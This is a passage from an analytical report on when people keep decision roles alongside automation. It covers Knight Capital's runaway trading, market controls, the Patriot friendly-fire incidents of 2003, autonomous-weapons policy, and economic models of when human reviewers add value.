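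When the market opened on 1 August, 212 small customer orders reached the eighth server. In 45 minutes it produced 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares, almost 1,500 a second. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million.

The people watching had several chances.

- From 8:01 a.m., Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails naming the old program. They were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
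- Senior staff saw a huge position build up on their main monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limits, gave no alarm and lagged when trading was heavy.
- The account concerned had a limit of $2 million. At the average pace of that morning, Knight would have passed it within a second, but nothing connected the limit to the software that sent the orders.
- Technicians trying to fix the fault removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so those began to run the old program too.

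Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technicians first had to work out what was happening, as an air traffic controller does when taking over from a failed computer, and the firm lost about $10 million a minute while they did.

### Checks before the trade and pauses after it

Knight violated a rule that the SEC had adopted in November 2010. Rule 15c3-5 requires firms with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls that stop orders with the wrong price or size, duplicate orders, and orders that would take the firm or a customer past a set financial limit. The chief executive must certify the controls every year. Knight lacked these controls at the last point before orders left the firm. The SEC noted that Knight could have compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. This would readily have shown that 212 incoming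 orders had produced millions of outgoing ones. Since 2018 European Union law has also required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function.

Trading halts deal with failures that spread beyond one firm. Within weeks of the flash crash, American exchanges proposed a five-minute pause in any S&P 500 share whose price moved too sharply, according to the SEC. They later replaced this with bands that limit each share's price to a range around its recent average. If the price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops the entire market for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020.

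A person can read the news and change a program's instructions in five minutes, but not in five seconds. Halts therefore give people some time to act when their judgement matters most. The short pause of 2010 also worked, probably because it gave trading firms time to place new offers. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more pauses of that kind, with an orderly auction to restart trading.

### How an exchange could slow the race

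Exchanges create the race by processing orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Budish and his co-authors proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, say a tenth of a second, and then carries them all out at a single price. In the example above, the market maker's cancellation and the rival's order would normally arrive in the same interval, so the cancellation would work. An eight-microsecond lead would matter only if the news came in the last eight microseconds of the interval, about one time in 12,500. If the market maker still cancelled too late, several rivals would have to outbid one another for its shares, pushing the price towards £10.005.

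The American exchange IEX instead delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds. During that time, its own computer can update the prices of orders that customers have tied to the wider market. The delay protects those orders but does little for an ordinary market maker, whose cancellation is held as long as a rival's order.

Neither method would bring people back into individual trades, because a tenth of a second is still shorter than a human reaction time. Batching also prevents new prices from forming between auctions. Aldridge argues that this delays the market's response to news and makes urgent traders wait half an interval on average. An extra twentieth of a second hardly matters to a pension fund, but a wait of several seconds could.

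### Slowing down alone

No major exchange has adopted frequent batch auctions, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024). An American exchange that did so would still compete with 15 other exchanges and more than 50 other venues trading the same shares, by Aquilina and colleagues' count. A trader who wanted to deal at once would go to one of them. By contrast, the FAA could slow all its traffic because no rival sells the same airspace.

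European experience suggests that a slow trading venue operating alongside fast ones depends on fast traders for its prices. Several European exchanges run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading, which spare some investors from competing on speed. The EU's markets regulator found that 99.9% of the orders in these auctions took their price from somewhere else, and about 80% of them traded halfway between the best buying and selling prices on the continuous market.

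Exchanges also profit from speed. In a talk summarised by a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of a venture capital firm, Budish explains that modern stock exchanges earn their money from selling data and fast connections rather than from trading fees. An exchange that ended the race would make its own products less valuable. Regulators have also been cautious. In 2020 the SEC rejected a plan by the exchange Cboe EDGA to delay only the orders that would trade against a waiting offer, which would have given market makers time to cancel their offers.

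Taiwan had a better chance than any American exchange of keeping trading slow enough for people. Its main exchange, the Taiwan Stock Exchange (TWSE), traded by auction for decades and shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014. Five seconds is long enough for a person to see a price and respond to it. On 23 March 2020 the exchange switched to continuous trading (TWSE, *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market*, 2024), although no local rival had taken its customers. One reason it gave was that the other major markets already traded continuously.

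Researchers disagree about whether investors gained.

| Who studied the switch | What they found |
|---|---|
| The exchange itself | Nearly 50% more orders, and more than 80% more value traded |
| Citadel Securities | More trading, narrower spreads and steadier prices, compared with Hong Kong |
| Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko | Market makers lost more to better-informed or faster traders, while other trading costs fell |
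| Lee and co-authors, reported by Aldridge | Trading became easier and prices more accurate for small and medium-sized companies, with little change for the largest |

The TWSE's own figures are the least useful, because the switch took place on the day the pandemic crash in American shares reached its lowest point, and trading then boomed in many countries. Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) tries to allow for this by using Hong Kong as a comparison, but Citadel Securities is one of the largest electronic market makers and profits from continuous trading.

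Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, have no such interest, and they think the race for speed probably drove the extra volume. Their estimate of the total cost is less settled, because an earlier draft found that trading costs rose, while the later one emphasises that savings elsewhere partly offset the losses. Lee and co-authors found that faster traders took more of the gains and that individual investors in smaller companies lost more. Together, these results suggest that Taiwan's auctions had held back trading in smaller shares while protecting slower investors, many of them private individuals. Taiwan's five-second auctions were also 50 times as long as the tenth-of-a-second auctions that Budish and his co-authors had in mind, so the results are a poor guide to how those would work.

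### Where people still trade

Ending the race for speed would not have kept people in trading decisions, because most share trades are too small to cover the cost of human review. In the London data, the typical cost of trading immediately was about 0.03%, or £1.50 on a £5,000 purchase.

By contrast, people still have an advantage in large corporate bond trades. Suppose an insurance company wants to sell $50 million of a bond that trades twice a month. The bond has no current price, and if the insurer advertises the sale, buyers will wait for the price to fall. So it contacts a few dealers, and one offers to buy the whole amount with the dealer's own money. If bargaining improves the price by 0.2 per cent, the insurer gains $100,000, which pays for a good deal of human time. The dealer also needs to know who might want the bond next month, and often learns this in conversation. As with a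 loan to a small bakery, the advantage comes from information that isn't in a database.

Industry estimates from 2023 and 2024 suggest that people still arranged more than half of American corporate bond trading by phone or chat. Smaller trades have moved to electronic platforms, where a customer can ask several dealers for a price at once and the dealers' software may answer. The human share is therefore largest for big trades in rarely traded bonds.

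Competition has also cut the human share of decisions about what to own, even though these don't require speed. At the end of 2023, American funds that copy an index held slightly more money than funds whose managers pick the investments. Index funds follow a simple rule, without AI, and they won customers largely because they were cheaper and because most managers failed to beat them after fees.

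AI agents built on large language models now threaten some of the work that people still do in trading. They usually take a second or more to answer, which is too slow for trading that happens in microseconds but fast enough for reading a company's accounts or negotiating over a bond. Aldridge describes software agents that already search for, negotiate over and pay for goods with little or no human involvement, and treats negotiation between agents as a successor to the dealer's phone call. There is still little public evidence on how many bond or investment decisions such agents make without human review.

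*Keynesian Folly* (2026), an opinion piece on the blog of the CFA Institute, the main professional body for investment analysts, argues that people will stay. In its account, a profitable pattern disappears once enough traders exploit it, so somebody has to notice when a model has stopped working and judge whether a new pattern makes economic sense. Patterns do disappear this way, whether people or programs trade on them, but the article assumes that only a person can do this work. An agent that can read the news, question a pattern and test it on past crises could do at least part of it, and a fund that used one would save on salaries. Investment managers are protected for now because a bad long-term decision can take years to show up, which makes it hard to prove that the agent is better.

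## Missile defence: a human veto measured in seconds

Exchanges could cancel the absurd trades after the flash crash, but nobody can undo a missile strike or the death of a pilot shot down by his own side. Armed forces also have a strong tradition that a person gives the order to kill. These high stakes and strong norms are not enough to keep people deciding in missile defence, because the enemy chooses when to attack and how fast the missiles fly.

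### Two ways to fire

A defensive battery on land or on a ship consists of a radar, a computer and launchers. The computer tracks each object in the sky and classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The next step depends on the operating mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the two modes of Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system. Hawley is a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory and had followed Patriot for more than 35 years.

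In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only when an operator authorises each shot, so the human is "in the loop". In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is "on the loop". The operator can also abort the interceptor, the defending missile, after launch. If the operator does nothing, an enemy missile may get through in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system may shoot down a friendly aircraft. Warships offer a similar choice, and their last line of defence is often a rapid-firing gun that can find and shoot at missiles by itself once the crew has switched it on.

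The automatic mode exists because the warning can be very short. The times in the table below are rough calculations. A missile flying five metres above the sea comes over the horizon about 28 kilometres from a radar mounted 20 metres above the water. For ballistic missiles, which coast unpowered for most of their flight, the table gives the time for the whole flight.

| Incoming missile | Time until it hits |
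|---|---|
| Sea-skimming, just below the speed of sound | About 95 seconds |
| Sea-skimming, three times the speed of sound | About 27 seconds |
| Ballistic, fired from 150 km away | About 3 minutes |
| Ballistic, fired from 600 km away | About 6 minutes |

The crew gets only part of this time, because the radar must find the missile and the interceptor must reach it. If 45 seconds remain for the decision, a trained operator can check one object, but with six missiles arriving together she has 7.5 seconds for each. Hawley accepts that such a "saturation attack" could overwhelm a crew that had to approve every shot. He also considers ballistic missile engagements too complex and too quick for direct human participation.

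Patriot took its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system that the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. No friendly fighters fly that high, and a wasted interceptor would hardly matter in a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, among other aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles. The war convinced the Army that it could trust the system, although scientists disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit.

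### The Patriot incidents of 2003

About 60 American and allied Patriot units took part in the invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that they engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of these engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

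In March a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado returning from a mission as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could fire at such missiles in self-defence, and this crew did. A British inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide.

Commanders then had units keep their launchers on standby so that somebody could check again before the automatic mode fired, but this precaution failed in April.

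1. Radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist.
2. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the units to prepare.
3. The units were in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready.
4. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found an American F-18 instead and destroyed it.

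The officer either didn't know that the units were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not stopped the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Nobody had decided to fire, although a person gave the order that released the shot and someone could have aborted it.

### What the inquiries found

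The Defense Science Board named three main failings. The equipment for distinguishing friendly aircraft from hostile ones performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries exchanged too little information with other radars and aircraft, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Army had also trained operators to trust software that ran largely automatically, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks.

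Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during those weeks, and Patriot units shot down two of the aircraft, or one for every 20,500 missions. But Iraq fired only nine missiles, so two of the eleven Patriot engagements were mistakes. If Iraq had fired 900, the same two mistakes would have been a tiny fraction of the engagements. The software's reliability therefore depended heavily on how many missiles the enemy fired, and crews had no way to learn this from drills.

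Hawley's explanation focuses on the crews. After 1991 the Army cut their training and put less experienced people in the operating positions. The training was mostly set drills, which prepared crews to follow the procedure but not to question the computer. Crews also faced the monitoring problem that Bainbridge described, which the general who asked for Hawley's help called "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system".

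He had warned the Army about this in 1992, so he had a personal stake in being proved right. But the Defense Science Board also blamed training that taught operators to trust the software, and a July 2003 Army briefing, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), recommended operating the system manually.

The Air Force first responded to the F-18 incident by barring Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. According to Hawley, ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more friendly aircraft were lost, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

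Later the Army added more checks to the chain of command and taught crews to query the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

### What "appropriate" human judgment requires

American air defence units had long been required to maintain "positive human control". Nobody clearly defined the term, and in Hawley's experience officials considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station".

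The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The updated version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. Lawfare points out that the directive does not ban any type of weapon, although many people inside and outside the Pentagon have believed it does.

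Missile defence systems are exempt from the senior review if they work under an operator's supervision, protect bases or crewed vehicles and ships from "time-critical or saturation attacks", and target objects, not people. Other approval procedures still apply.

"Appropriate" has no agreed definition. According to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the United States told the UN in 2016 that the wording was deliberately flexible. Tan lists the time available among the factors that determine how much judgment is appropriate. An operator with ten seconds can therefore meet the standard by doing less than one with ten minutes. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this ambiguity when it revised the directive.

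Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for binding international law that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict and those that target people. It wants other autonomous weapons to be limited in their targets, area, duration and setting, and supervised by people who can step in and switch them off in time. These rules would not require a person to approve each shot, so a well-supervised missile defence system could comply.

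### Rival states and reluctant suppliers

Competitive pressure comes from rival armed forces. If one side's crews need thirty seconds to approve a shot, the other side can gain by attacking with missiles that give them only twenty, or with more missiles than they can check. A country that requires human approval when its enemies don't may lose ships, so slowing down alone is even less attractive for it than for a stock exchange.

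American policy moved further towards speed in 2026. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) interprets a presidential memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*). On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

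The memorandum also bars suppliers from disabling, without approval, AI models that the military already uses, according to Constantin's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) adds that the memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

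The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and in March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

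The dispute concerns general AI models, not Patriot's software, but the two sides fear the same two errors that missile crews face. Anthropic argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and might attack the wrong target. The court's majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly restricted model could shut down during an operation. A supplier's refusal is a weak way to keep people in the decision, because the Pentagon can buy from another company.

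An international treaty would bind rivals to the same rules, but countries have discussed one for more than a decade without starting to negotiate it. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and which works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In November 2025, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5 to call for finishing the groundwork for negotiations, with the United States and Russia voting against.

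A year later Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations under the convention. The week of talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Russia had blocked formal negotiations, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

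### Should the law require a person to approve each shot?

Three good arguments support a binding requirement. Operators may know things the computer doesn't, such as that a group of friendly aircraft is due back along a certain route. A rule also makes it clearer whom to hold responsible for a wrongful attack. And if every major power obeyed it, none would be at a disadvantage for giving its crews more time.

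The last argument is weaker than it looks, because other countries would struggle to check whether a state was complying. Inspectors can count missiles, but the difference between approval and veto in Patriot is a setting that the crew can change during a battle. The rule would therefore do little to reassure a government that fears its rival is cheating.

Human approval doesn't guarantee a good decision either. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The captain gave the order himself. The official inquiry found that the ship's computer had correctly recorded the airliner climbing while sailors reported that it was descending towards them. The crew were fighting small boats and had only minutes to identify the aircraft. A year earlier two Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on another American warship,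 the *Stark*. Its crew had left the ship's automatic gun on standby, though the gun might not have stopped the missiles.

Approval also needs a working connection between the person and the weapon. An enemy can cut off a drone from its operator by jamming the radio link, but this is less of a problem for a crew sitting beside its launcher. A former Pentagon official argued in War on the Rocks that jamming in the war in Ukraine had shown the need for AI-enabled weapons.

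The case for requiring human approval is strongest for offensive weapons, because an attacker can more often choose to wait. Even then, the situation can change after approval. In Tan's example, a commander approves a drone strike on a formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is then unclear whether the approval covers searching for individual tanks nearby.

A compromise that allowed automatic fire at missiles but required human approval for anything that might have people inside would rely on the computer's classification, which the human is supposed to check. Both aircraft shot down in 2003 were hit by fire aimed at what the computer had labelled a missile.

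Requiring an operator's approval in the last seconds would keep a person at the console but change few outcomes, because she would have to accept the computer's identification of the incoming object. The rules can demand more of the people who decide beforehand whether to switch on the automatic mode, for how long and over which area. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, which commanders can draw on a map hours before an attack. The operator can then use her own judgment if the Army has taught her when to doubt the screen and the attack leaves her time to do so.

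## What predicts a lasting human role

Air traffic controllers and missile crews both make decisions in seconds, and a mistake by either can kill hundreds of people. Controllers still give the orders, while a missile crew may have only a few seconds to stop the computer. Neither speed nor danger explains that difference, so other features of the two sectors must matter.

### Seven sectors compared

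The last column of the table lists four human roles: deciding, handling the exceptions that software passes on, watching while software acts, and signing what software proposes.

| Case | Time a decision allows | Who gains by automating first | Who pays for an error | What the law requires of a person | What the person adds | What is left of the human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology, United States | Minutes to days | Hospitals and practices, a little | The patient, then the radiologist, the hospital and their insurers | A physician reads and signs, with rare exceptions | Findings that no tool looks for, advice to other doctors | Decides |
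| Breast screening, Europe | Days | Public programmes short of radiologists | The woman whose cancer goes unnoticed | National guidelines vary, and some demand human readers | Symptoms the woman reports, judgement on recalls | Decides on recalls, handles exceptions where software clears normal scans |
| Courts | Minutes to weeks | Hardly anyone | Defendants and victims, since judges are immune | A judge decides and gives reasons | Facts from the hearing, mercy, accountability | Decides |
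| Air traffic control | Seconds to minutes | Hardly anyone, as there is one provider | People on board | Pilots obey TCAS, the cockpit collision-avoidance system, over a controller | Skill in unusual situations, a fallback when systems fail | Decides, except in the last half-minute |
| Lending | Days, if the customer waits | The lender | The lender on a bad loan, the applicant on a wrong refusal | Reasons for a refusal (US), a review on request (EU) | Information that is not in the file | Handles exceptions, decides many business loans |
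| Securities trading | Microseconds | The fastest firm | The trading firm, sometimes the whole market | Automatic controls that the chief executive certifies (US) | Strategy, limits, contacts in bond markets | Watches |
| Missile defence | Seconds to minutes | Either side's armed forces | People under attack, or friendly aircrews and civilians | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" (US) | Knowledge of friendly flights | Watches in automatic mode, signs in semi-automatic mode |

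No single factor in the table predicts whether humans keep a lasting role. Lenders and breast-screening programmes both have days to decide, but software settles most credit card applications, while radiologists still read nearly every mammogram.

### When a reviewer is worth her wages

A simple rule helps to show how the columns interact. It is a home-made illustration, and no study has tested it. An organisation that already has capable software should keep a human reviewer when

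e·r·L − s·F + P ≥ w + d·t

The left side is the reviewer's average value per case, and the right side is what she costs. The figures below are invented and describe a clinic whose software reads scans.

| Symbol | Meaning | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| e | Share of cases the machine gets wrong | 3 in 10,000 |
| r | Share of those errors the person corrects | One half |
| L | Loss from each machine error | $300,000 |
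| s | Share of right decisions the person spoils | 1% |
| F | Loss from each spoiled decision | $500 |
| P | Penalty or lost custom avoided, per case, by having a person | $0 |
| w | Wages per case | $30 |
| d·t | Cost of each second of delay, times the seconds the person takes | $0 |

The reviewer's corrections save an average of $45 per scan, and the decisions she makes worse cost $5. Her review is therefore worth $40 per scan and costs $30, so the clinic keeps her.

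Across 10,000 scans, the reviewer corrects 1.5 errors and changes about 100 correct decisions to wrong ones, so the clinic is less accurate with her than without her. Keeping her is still worthwhile because a missed cancer is 600 times as bad as a needless follow-up, a difference that error rates alone don't capture.

The clinic would drop her if she caught a third of the errors instead of half, because she would then be worth $25. L also counts only what the clinic pays. If patients bore two-thirds of each loss, she would be worth just $10 to the clinic, and it would drop her even though patients would then lose an average of $30 a scan. A higher P favors keeping her, and P rises when an insurer refuses to cover diagnoses by software alone or customers insist on a person. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Forces That Shape AI’s Uneven Progress* reports that airline passengers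 still expect a human in the cockpit and predicts that cargo and military aircraft will fly without pilots first.

A trading firm with the same figures might also lose $4 for each second it waits, because prices move. A reviewer who needs five seconds would then cost the firm $20 in delay on top of her $30 in wages, and the firm would drop her even though she corrects as many errors as before. In real share trading, the delay alone would lose the trade.

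Competition forces an organisation to keep human reviewers only where their work is worth what it costs. A lender that spends $50 on a review worth $40 loses $10 each time, and a rival without reviewers can offer a lower rate. The FAA and the courts have no such rival. They can keep reviewers who fail this test, either out of habit or because they value something the test leaves out. They can also drop reviewers who are worth the cost, since an unhappy defendant can't take his case elsewhere.

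The rule needs a figure for e, which is much easier to get in some sectors than in others. Lenders can work it out fairly quickly from loans that went bad, while air traffic regulators and courts struggle to get it at all. European cancer screening is somewhere in between because it can draw on cancer registers. People have kept most of the decisions where errors are hardest to count, probably because a cautious authority that can't measure e assumes it is high. Missile defence is an exception. Patriot fired only eleven times in the 2003 war, too few to measure e, but the Army still used the automatic mode because it saw no other way to stop ballistic missiles.

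### Do reviewers correct more than they spoil?

Experimenters can roughly estimate r and s by comparing how people, an AI, and people with the AI perform on the same task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 such results from 106 experiments. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of the better of the two alone. The loss came from tasks in which people choose between fixed options (−0.27), as radiologists, bail judges and loan officers usually do. In tasks where people create something, such as a text or an image, the combination beat the better of the two by 0.19, though that could be chance.

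One of the experiments they included shows that people working with an AI can do better or worse than the AI alone. The AI was right 73% of the time in each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they overturned more of its right answers than its wrong ones. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which means they corrected at least 63% of its errors. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software. If they are right, a human reviewer is least useful where the software already outperforms her, as it did in the car loan experiment and for most of the bail judges.

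Newer models haven't reversed the pattern. Margondai and colleagues describe a study in which doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated their analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the papers. The new set of experiments was larger and almost entirely different, and all the experiments used generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The uncertainty ranges of the two analyses overlap, so the shortfall has not clearly grown.

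In the new analysis, the human authors checked only 30 papers at each stage, and results vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any one workplace. One secondary finding relevant to the seven cases is that teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. European screening programmes divide the work this way when software clears the normal mammograms and radiologists read the rest. The analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the better results, because the experiments that did so may have differed in other ways.

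*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), a reply published in September 2026, attributed the results of the 2024 analysis to the design of the experiments. Only ten of the 74 papers behind that analysis included conditions in which participants learned whether they had been right, and the typical participant judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice. When the AI explained its answers and participants got feedback, the human and AI together did 0.3 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone, though the true difference could be zero. With explanations but no feedback, they did 0.31 standard deviations worse. No experiment varied the feedback itself, so this is only a correlation, though a promising one.

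If feedback does make reviewers useful, several of the seven sectors are poorly suited to human review. A radiologist may not hear about a missed cancer for two years, and a bail judge never learns what the people she jailed would have done if released. Loan officers do get feedback, but the same record of good and bad loans also trains and tests the software that might replace them.

Another way to get value from people is to ask for their opinion before they see the machine's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed doctors and AI models were more accurate than doctors or AI alone, because the two made different mistakes. Berger and colleagues also accept that combining independent judgements by a statistical formula works well. However, this costs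 more because a doctor who makes her own diagnosis takes as long as she would without the software, so w does not fall.

### Time and rivals

Too little time to decide predicts that people will not have a role, but enough time does not predict that they will. In the seven cases, no one approves decisions that leave too little time to consider them.

Having plenty of time for a decision does not ensure that humans keep making it, as credit card applications show. The time available is also partly a choice, since an air traffic provider without competitors can accept lower capacity to keep the work at a pace humans can manage.

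Comparing courts with private arbitration is the closest this report comes to a controlled test of how competition affects the human role. Both decide disputes under law, but AI has gone further in arbitration, where providers compete.

Competition pushes a sector towards automation only if an organisation can gain by going first. In mammography, American hospitals compete, unlike European programmes, yet they dropped fewer human readings. An American hospital that went first would have put its payments and insurance cover at risk.

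### Stakes, liability and the law

High stakes don't always keep decisions with humans, though many people expect them to. Humans largely still decide in courts and radiology, but the Patriot air-defence system can fire by itself, and pilots must follow instructions from TCAS, the automatic collision-avoidance system, over a controller's. Mistakes do more harm when the stakes are high, whoever makes them, so high stakes favour the more reliable decision-maker or the only one quick enough.

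Stakes help the person in a narrower way, by paying for her time, as they do in large business loans and bond trades.

Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, offers a different list of features that should keep computer-based tasks in human hands.

- The consequences are irreversible.
- The work depends on personal relationships.
- People dispute what the rules mean.
- Opponents adapt to whatever the software does.
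- A particular person has to answer for the outcome.

Li expects the most resistant tasks to combine three or more of these. Missile defence combines at least three, since the shot cannot be undone, the enemy adapts and a commander must answer for the decision, but the software may still fire. Li also gives a trader's order as an example of irreversibility, and machines now place millions of such orders. The list works much better for judges, whose rules are open to dispute and who answer for their rulings in public. It explains why people want a human to decide, but it does not account for a rival or an enemy who may make that impossible.

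Liability helps explain the outcome in American radiology, where insurers exclude diagnoses by software alone, and in lending, where the lender bears its own losses on bad loans. It does not explain why judges have kept their role, since they are immune from damages claims. Liability can also move, and when the maker of the retinal test IDx-DR accepted it, clinics lost one reason to pay for a human to check the result. Where liability stays with whoever signs, it preserves the human signature but not necessarily human judgement, because an organisation may mainly want somebody to blame.

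The law is a good predictor of whether a person will be present, as it is in courts, arbitration and American radiology.

But legislators find it much easier to require that a person be involved than to require that the person affect the decision. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title term for advertising a "human in the loop" without showing that this person has any effect. They point out that some GDPR rights apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add a person in name only. The SCHUFA judgment on credit scores closed part of this loophole. The American requirement of "positive human control" over air defence had the same weakness, because officials accepted anyone at the console.

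### Information the software lacks

People improved on software mainly when they had information the software lacked, such as a small firm's history with its supplier or the aggravating circumstances in a bail case. Having such information is the best-supported reason to expect a person to improve decisions.

Whether people have information that an algorithm lacks is a poor predictor of who makes the decision. Air traffic computers already have the positions of the aircraft, but human controllers still keep them apart. A missile operator may know that friendly aircraft are due back but have no time to use that information. People can also lose this advantage as more information goes online.

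### Jobs made of linked tasks

Some features predict whether a job survives rather than who makes the decision. One is the job's breadth, and the main economic theory about it comes from *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993), named after the kind of seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, a mistake in any one of several tasks spoils the product, so the qualities of the tasks multiply. A product that needs ten tasks keeps about 90% of its value if each is done to 99% of perfection, but only 60% if each is done to 95%.

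Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add a worker with a fixed amount of time and a machine that can take over tasks at a given quality. For example, a worker might have nine hours for three tasks, and her quality on each task equals the hours she spends on it. Software can do any of the tasks at a quality of 3, and the example ignores its price.

| Tasks the software does | Worker's hours on each remaining task | Qualities multiplied | Value |
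|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 |
| One | 4.5 | 3 × 4.5 × 4.5 | 60.75 |
| Two | 9 | 3 × 3 × 9 | 81 |
| All three | 0 | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 |

The worker becomes more valuable as she loses tasks, because she can concentrate on the rest. If she originally did each task at a quality of 3, software with a quality of about 1.33 could take over the first without lowering the total value. Automating the last task with software of quality 3 would lose two-thirds of the value, and the software would need a quality of 9 to avoid a loss. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that pay can rise under partial automation, and that indices that simply add up a job's automatable tasks overstate how many people will be displaced.

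Much depends on the assumption that quality grows with the time spent on a task. A radiologist with fewer scans to read might give surgeons better advice, but a five-minute phone call would not be twice as good if it lasted ten. If the extra time adds nothing, the value stays at 27 and the hospital can employ fewer radiologists or treat more patients. The hospital may also redefine the job. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans imagines a hospital that either combines advising doctors with supervising the AI or gives these tasks to two different specialists.

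Jobs with few tasks are more exposed to automation. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay in the economics newsletter aleximas, gives the example of a firm that must spend $10 million to automate a task. The investment saves a whole salary if that is the worker's only remaining task, but not if the worker still has 19 others. This fits the case of the clerks who carried orders across the trading floor, and it is a second reason for concern about radiologists who read scans from home all day.

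Narrow jobs may also disappear suddenly. *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, argues that automating the first few of a group of linked tasks changes output very little, because workers still do some of those tasks by hand to stay good at the others. Automating the rest has a larger effect because the firm can then adopt the machine fully. A period when AI hardly changes a profession is therefore weak evidence that the profession is safe.

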